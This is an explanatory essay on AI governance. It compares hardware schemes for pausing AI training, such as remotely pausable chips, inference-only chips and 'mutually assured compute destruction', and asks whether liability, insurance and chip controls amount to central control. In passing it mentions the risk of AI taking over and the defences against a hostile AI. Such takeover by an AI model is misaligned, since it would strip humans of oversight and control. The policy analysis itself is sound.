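AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, contains the most detailed set of chip rules. It describes a global pause, which Scott Alexander prefers to letting the careful companies race ahead. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and delay it until 2040. They make AI research public so that dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders. AI Futures Project presents the scenario mainly as a recommendation and does not expect governments to follow it.

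Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes what the regulation would involve. Factories, large buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections. Buyers would need government permission to resell chips. Data centres would have to be very secure, and those that trained AI would publish basic facts about their training runs and be able to prove what code they were running. Eventually, either the United States or China could halt the chips' work at any time.

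The permission to resell is plainly a licence. Whether data centres are licensed depends on whether they may operate before passing an inspection. The switches are not licences, because the chips run unless someone stops them. Accidental shutdowns are therefore less likely than in Buterin's scheme, since the chips would keep running if an official forgot to act. Deliberate misuse would be about as easy, because one government could stop the chips on its own. Both holders of a switch also have large armies, and no body without military ties would hold a switch.

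The switches are meant to make cheating pointless. Buteau explains in *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that if the agreement collapsed, each side could disable or destroy the computers the other might use to rush ahead. The plan's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction. Governments would also auction permits for scarce automation capacity and pay the proceeds to citizens. An auction restricts entry by price, so it resembles a large tax more than a licence, as long as anyone may bid.

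Alexander compares the chip rules with American controls on medicines such as Xanax, under which manufacturers and pharmacies also register and undergo inspection. Those controls annoy doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, but they have not produced a surveillance state. He expects Plan A to raise chip prices by perhaps a few per cent. He also notes that the Trump administration introduced several chip controls in January 2026, including checks on chipmakers' customers, and that hardly anyone complained.

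The comparison is a reasonable answer to fears about home computers. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. It would consider limits on consumer hardware only if production were heading for about twice today's level, and even then it might have the chips redesigned so that they could not be used to train AI.

Alexander's comparison is less relevant to concentrated power, because nobody can use Xanax to run an economy. The plan would also ban companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. In exchange, they would have to publish their research, so that any company with enough compute could build a comparable model. Alexander worries that a government might adopt the ban and drop the duty to publish. Buterin would probably dislike the exchange anyway, since EconoTimes reported in December 2026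 that he wanted broader access to open-weight AI.

A long pause also becomes harder to enforce if companies keep adding chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows that as compute grows, the other side has less time to respond to secret training. If 100,000 chips would need six months to overtake the frozen frontier, 200,000 of the same chips might need about three, even though the models known to inspectors have not changed.

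### Chips that cannot train

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, wants a "hardwired" pause, in which chipmakers would stop making chips that can train AI and instead make inference-only chips, which can run a finished model but are useless for training a new one. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, says these chips would run only approved models, even if stolen or smuggled abroad. Companies could then keep building data centres without adding to the world's training capacity.

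The pause might last ten years. Two of Krueger's co-authors, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that governments would have to register existing chips and verify that nobody was training on them. Fithian thinks tax and sales records would help locate the chips, because a business that hid $10 million of equipment from tax authorities would lose a large deduction. Krueger says governments could find and control more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. Fithian also thinks cheating on the necessary scale would be hard to hide, since training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months.

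The new chips are not ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates them as moderately feasible within one to four years, and warns that people could probably adapt some of today's inference chips for training easily. A company could prevent that by building one approved model permanently into each chip, which would make the chip hard to misuse but worthless once people wanted a different model.

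The ban on making training chips involves no licence, but the list of approved models is different because somebody would have to decide which models go on it. A developer left off the list could not use the new chips, and the hardware would enforce that decision more strictly than any court. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Krueger's colleagues also suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" that might keep some training chips. Someone would have to choose who could work there, which would probably mean licensing a small number of scientists.

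A hardwired pause could also entrench today's leading companies, even if officials approved every existing model. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling their models for ten years while no newcomer could train a better one, though existing open-weight models would provide some competition. Buterin's pause would be harsher on the leaders, because it would stop most of their machines from both training and running models. That is fairer to newcomers, but it would do so much economic damage that signers might wait too long to use it.

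Any of these pauses could more easily leave small computers unmonitored if it came early. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that forbids large training runs and moves large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, while leaving people free to run existing models. But if somebody had already trained a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would also have to monitor any small cluster that could run it.

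### A handful of factories

All these schemes are plausible because a few companies dominate the chip industry. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most AI chips, using a process that probably only two or three plants support. Two or three companies dominate the special memory the chips need. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm. A government that wanted a trusted chip in nearly every new AI machine could start with fewer than ten companies, without searching private homes.

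These companies would need a government order, because customers would hardly choose a machine that foreign officials could turn off if they could buy one that nobody could. The United States could give that order to Nvidia, and Taiwan could give it to TSMC. Either government could later change its order, for example to make the chips check serial numbers. To keep Buterin's scheme from turning into licensing, a treaty would have to fix the form of the message and let other countries inspect the chips' design. Inspectors would also have to look for tampering, since owners would have physical access to the machines for years.

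China is the largest gap because it is building its own supply chain. Fithian thinks other countries could slow a superpower that openly refused to pause, but would find it much harder to impose a pause than to agree on one. He and his colleagues studied only the case in which the United States and China each want to stop if they can verify that the other has stopped.

### Buterin on data centres

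Buterin has lately defended a much cruder way to slow AI, limiting data centre construction. Frances reports that 28 of the 41 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026 proposed a ban or moratorium on building, and Krueger says that 40 of the 41 results went against the industry. In a post that week, Buterin disagreed with the "strong emotional reaction" against the movement to restrict data centres and made his case without "doomer arguments". He argued that a slowdown would give defenders time, and that slowing AI by one year would slow research by much less than a year because much besides AI holds research back. He concluded that slower growth in compute "seems quite net good".

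His point that better algorithms can make up for fewer machines also suggests how long a soft pause could last. If algorithms tripled what a machine could do each year, they would cancel a tenfold cut in compute after about two years and a hundredfold cut after about four. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers need compute for experiments, but the tenfold cut could be relied on for only about one or two years.

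Buterin may not expect governments to agree to any brake on AI. Five days before the post, Dobler (2026) summarised Buterin's view in *Vitalik Buterin warnt* as that a brake was hopeless. The wording is Dobler's, and it is compatible with the post, since someone can welcome a slowdown without expecting countries to agree on a pause.

A local ban on building data centres does not need a treaty or a new chip. It is not a licence if it applies to every builder, but it favours companies that already have data centres, because a newcomer cannot build one there. It also leaves existing machines running, so it would not help much in the emergency for which Buterin designed the soft pause.

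## Whether relying on the state makes a mechanism central

A critic can argue that d/acc contradicts itself. Liability, compulsory insurance, audits and pausable chips bind unwilling developers only because a state can use force against them. Anything that rests on state force is central control. D/acc rejects central control, so its supporters should reject all these measures.

The critic is mostly right that the mechanisms rely on the state. A developer can ignore the White House Accord but not a court's judgment, and few customers would buy a pausable chip unless governments required it. But d/acc does not reject central power as absolutely as the critic supposes. Buterin wants to avoid "handing over more power to centralized authorities", which allows for the powers they already have, and he calls centralised control a spectrum. Towards the extreme end, everybody wears a "freedom tag"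 that constantly uploads video and audio for machines to check. A milder example is the secrecy that protects some food and vaccine makers from public scrutiny. The critic therefore has to show that the mechanisms add to central power, not just that they use it.

### Backing and discretion

Property and contract also depend on state force. A farmer who sues a trespasser relies on a judge and, if the trespasser won't leave, on the police. But no official decides who may farm. If relying on courts were enough to make something central, a valley of independent farmers would be as centralised as a collective farm run by a ministry. An anarchist might accept that, but the objection would then apply to nearly all commerce, not to d/acc in particular.

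The history of company law shows that state backing can grow while officials lose discretion. Until 1844, the founders of an English company generally needed a royal charter or their own Act of Parliament to incorporate, so they had to persuade politicians that their company deserved one. Parliament then let most founders incorporate by registering. In 1855 it added limited liability, so shareholders could lose only what they had invested. The courts now protected many more investors from a company's creditors, but a registrar could not reject founders for their politics.

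The line between state backing and state discretion is less clear when the law is vague. A judge deciding whether a developer took reasonable care has some discretion, and a judge deciding whether to order a model off the market has more. But judges normally have to wait for somebody to bring a dispute, and then have to hear both sides and explain their decision, whereas a licensing official may not have to do any of this.

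### Three kinds of decentralisation

*The meaning of decentralization* (Buterin 2017, also published by FEE as *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*) distinguishes three senses of the word to clear up arguments about blockchains. Architectural decentralisation depends on how many computers make up a system and how many can fail at once without stopping it. Political decentralisation depends on how many people or organisations control those computers. A system is logically decentralised if both halves would keep working after it was cut in two, users included. The English language is logically decentralised, but a blockchain is not, because its users must all agree on one record.

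Buterin applies the same distinctions to law. Civil law relies on a central law-making body, while common law develops from the rulings of many judges. He considers both logically centralised, since the law is supposed to be the same for everyone.

The distinctions also work for AI rules if courts, insurers and certifiers take the place of computers.

| Mechanism | Architectural | Political | Logical |
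|---|---|---|---|
| Liability under common law | Decentralised, with many courts | Mostly decentralised, with many judges and juries | Central within each jurisdiction |
| Insurance from competing companies | Decentralised | Fairly decentralised, though the state supervises insurers | Mixed, with one legal minimum but varied terms |
| A single insurer for frontier AI | Central | Central | Central |
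| Competing certifiers | Decentralised | Mixed, because one commission can remove any of them | Decentralised if each writes its own standard |
| Soft pause | Central, because one missing signature stops every machine | Mixed, because three bodies must agree to run the machines but any one can stop them | Central, with one message for all |
| Local bans on data centres | Decentralised | Decentralised | Decentralised |

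Local bans on data centres are the clearest counterexample to the claim that state force means central control. Such a ban depends entirely on state force, but one county can adopt it while a neighbouring county allows construction.

The soft pause shows that logical centralisation can be useful, because a single message for every machine stops the signers from favouring some over others.

*The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z, argues that only the political sense of "decentralisation" is useful, because engineers already have better words for the other two. This is a fair point about the charge against d/acc, since a hundred courts that all take orders from one minister do little to limit the minister's power. But the other two senses help reveal weaknesses that counting decision-makers would miss.

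One such weakness is common mode failure, in which parts that seem independent all fail for the same reason. In the essay that FEE reprinted, Buterin worried that a single company might make most of the machines that secure a blockchain, and that somebody might bribe or coerce it into adding a hidden way to shut them down. His soft pause would deliberately put a similar switch into AI hardware. The switch would be public, but a single flaw in the chip could let an attacker bypass all three signers. Ball warns that a government-mandated monitoring mechanism on AI chips would at the very least be a security hole. He notes that Chinese hackers got into American telephone networks partly through access that the law required for police wiretaps.

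### When one repair leads to another

A stronger argument against d/acc is that each mechanism can lead to the next. Liability fails when companies cannot pay, so a legislature requires insurance. Insurers need a way to measure the risk, so they ask for standards. Somebody has to check compliance, so the state approves auditors. A determined developer can still ignore the insurers and auditors, so governments add controls to the chips. People who agreed only to lawsuits could end up with several gatekeepers, each able to stop a developer.

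Even fairly accurate gatekeepers can do a lot of harm when a newcomer needs approval from all of them. Suppose there are four, and each wrongly refuses 10 per cent of sound newcomers, independently of the others. A sound newcomer then has a 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, chance of getting past all four, so about a third of sound newcomers never start.

Competition at each stage would let more sound newcomers through. If a newcomer could apply to any of three insurers, then any of three auditors, and so on, the chance of all three refusing at any one stage would be 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent. More than 99 per cent of sound newcomers would get through all four stages. The benefit disappears if the competitors make the same mistakes, as they might if every insurer relied on the same certificate.

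Anthropic's lobbying suggests that the pressure to add powers is real. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company mostly asked for transparency rules until Amodei decided they were no longer enough, pointing to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had disrupted cybersecurity. He then called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency that could block or withdraw models. By November 2026, he also wanted a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

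In this case the proposed powers grew, but the testing rules would still cover only the largest developers. A company would have to train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

American export controls did spread. According to Ball, the Biden administration began in October 2022 with a "small yard, high fence" policy, meaning strict control of a narrow range of products. Chips still reached China through smugglers and legal loopholes, so officials widened the rules. Within about two years, they were trying to regulate the worldwide spread of advanced models and large groups of chips. The Trump administration dropped that plan in 2025 but later extended the controls to foreign data centres. Officials had chosen the narrow scope themselves, and they abandoned it after the first serious attempts at evasion.

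### Where the sequence can stop

A legislature can often repair one mechanism without creating another gatekeeper. If AI companies cannot pay for the harm they cause, for example, the legislature could make their shareholders pay more. Until the 1930s, shareholders in a failed American national bank could owe its creditors up to the face value of their shares, on top of losing their investment.

The company in the earlier example has $10 billion in assets and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. If its shareholders owed another $10 billion after a disaster, the expected loss to the company and its owners would rise from $10 million a year to $20 million. That is still too little to justify the $50 million precaution, but the rule would strengthen the incentive without requiring anyone's approval.

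A public fund can also replace insurance that companies cannot get. Ball recounts that in the 1980s, fear of lawsuits made insurance unaffordable or unavailable for vaccine makers, day-care providers and many others. For vaccines, Congress created a fund that compensates injured people and is financed by a small tax on each dose. Ball cites estimates that about 85 per cent of the fund's spending reaches victims, compared with roughly half in ordinary injury lawsuits. The fund does not decide who may sell vaccines, and it has no need to, because the FDA already does. A similar fund for unlicensed AI would compensate the victims of reckless developers without making those developers more careful, unless the tax rose with the risk.

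Standards need not lead to compulsory approval either. Under California's SB 813, an audit is evidence that a court may consider, and insurers can set crude premiums without an official standard. Buterin would skip these stages and go straight from liability to the hardware pause. This would avoid most of the private gatekeepers in the sequence, but the last resort would be much more drastic.

How much safety a country gives up by stopping early depends on how bad the remaining risks are. If the country relies only on lawsuits, the company in the example never buys the precaution. Some people would accept that to keep the market open. They might not accept it if the harm were human extinction, because then nobody could sue.

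Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* uses this point to argue for licensing. It describes limited liability as a privilege from the state, justified only if insurance, regulation or compensation deals with the harm that companies do to others. Since nobody can compensate for an existential catastrophe afterwards, it calls for licences, tests before deployment and a legal power to halt dangerous work. The argument shows that some rules must apply before the harm, but a uniform limit on compute would do so without officials choosing among applicants.

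But a uniform limit may not be enough. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. The companies would then shift compute from research on more capable models to safety research and serving customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to prepare a more durable agreement.

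Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects the two countries would have to slow down together. On these estimates, a domestic system of lawsuits and audits leaves most of the danger in place. For someone like Naam, who doubts that a model by itself could threaten human survival, stopping at liability leaves much less danger unaddressed.

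Stopping early could also lead to more central control later. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to slow AI eventually, and warns that they will choose a flawed method if nobody has worked out a better one. After a serious accident, a legislature in a hurry might well copy the licensing agencies it already knows. D/acc supporters therefore have reason to design a limited form of hardware control, even if they hope never to need it.

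Some people can accept liability without having to follow the sequence. But those who believe that a single uncooperative developer could cause an irreversible disaster will find it hard to resist, because they can't rely on measures that only work on people with something to lose.

### What works without new state power

Customers can impose safety rules through ordinary contracts. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, over 200 clothing brands joined an agreement on factory safety. Independent inspectors examined the brands' suppliers, and the brands had to stop buying from a factory that refused to make repairs. The agreement was legally binding, so it relied on existing courts, but it needed no new government agency.

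Hospitals and banks could make similar demands of AI developers. The demands would work best on a developer that depended on those customers. A factory in Bangladesh could escape the agreement by selling to other brands, and an AI developer could sell to less careful buyers or keep its most dangerous model for its own use.

Employees can also refuse to do the work. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and says customers sometimes have a similar influence. Even so, he wants legislation. He also has an obvious interest in describing his company as a good example.

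Google's experience shows how much workers can achieve by refusing to take part. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google did not renew the contract, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Refusal is more powerful when very few people have the necessary skills, but developers will need fewer willing experts as AI takes over more of the research.

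Defensive technology does not depend on the dangerous developer's cooperation. Buterin wants the defences that protect people from hackers, pandemics and misinformation to also protect them from a hostile AI.

Some of these defences can work even if many people ignore them. In Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042, 60 per cent of people wear a mask when an air tester detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak ends. Suppose, for example, that each infected person would normally infect four others and air filters halve that to two. If 60 per cent of infected people then stay at home and infect nobody, the average falls to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. But someone has to install the filters before the virus appears, and nobody knows whether any defence would work against an AI far more intelligent than its defenders.

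Many of these defences are public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay, so companies may not find them profitable. Buterin's answer includes quadratic funding, which favours projects with many supporters. If donors give c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives (√c₁ + √c₂ + ...)², and a matching fund pays whatever the donors did not. A hundred people who give $1 each would earn their project $10,000, while one person who gives $100 would earn it only $100. In practice, the organisers scale the awards to fit the matching fund.

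Quadratic funding doesn't require an official to choose the winning projects, but Buterin acknowledges the complaint that it turns into a popularity contest. It can neglect obscure software that thousands of other programs depend on, which is the kind defenders need to secure. Under his newer scheme, deep funding, jurors answer simpler questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and competing AI models extend the jurors' judgments to many more projects. Either scheme could pay for better defences, but neither could make a developer stop. Somebody would also still have to provide the money, either voluntarily or through taxes.

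### Limits that held and limits that failed

Where a mechanism needs a gatekeeper, lawmakers can limit the gatekeeper's power. A duty to give reasons makes favouritism easier to detect, and a right of appeal lets someone else correct it. But a two-year appeal is of little use to an AI company if its model will be obsolete within a year.

American film censorship law has a remedy for delay. Maryland once required cinemas to get a state board's approval before showing a film. In 1962 Ronald Freedman, who ran a Baltimore cinema, showed one without submitting it, although the state agreed that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1965. It held that a censor must quickly either approve a film or go to court and prove that the state may ban it, and that the court must decide promptly. Maryland rewrote its law and kept the board until 1981, but the board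 could no longer block a film by doing nothing.

The Court based these rules on freedom of speech, so they might not apply to AI safety tests, but a legislature could adopt them anyway. Anthropic's draft bill already resembles them, because the government would have to persuade a judge to suspend a model. The drawback is that an overworked agency might fail to catch a dangerous model before the deadline.

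An expiry date helped to end the licensing of English printing. The licensing act of 1662 was temporary. It lapsed in 1679, Parliament revived it in 1685, and in 1695 the House of Commons declined to renew it. The Commons complained mainly about practical matters, such as the Stationers' monopoly and the trouble the act caused for booksellers. Supporters of a free press did not have to win a vote on the principle, because the act would end unless both houses agreed to continue it.

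An expiry date limits a power less when the person who holds the power can also renew it. In 1992 Congress let American states fine federal facilities, including military ones, for breaking hazardous waste laws. This limited the government's habit of exempting itself, but the president could still exempt a site for a year at a time if the national interest required it. After former workers sued over the burning of toxic waste at a secret Air Force base at Groom Lake, Nevada, President Clinton exempted the base in 1995 from waste rules if following them might reveal classified information. His successor kept renewing the exemption.

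Under Buterin's soft pause, the machines would need new permission every week, and the signers could withhold it for as long as the chips lasted. A treaty could make that power expire by requiring manufacturers to build chips that no longer need signatures after a fixed date. Governments that wanted to keep the power would then have to reach a new agreement and install new hardware.
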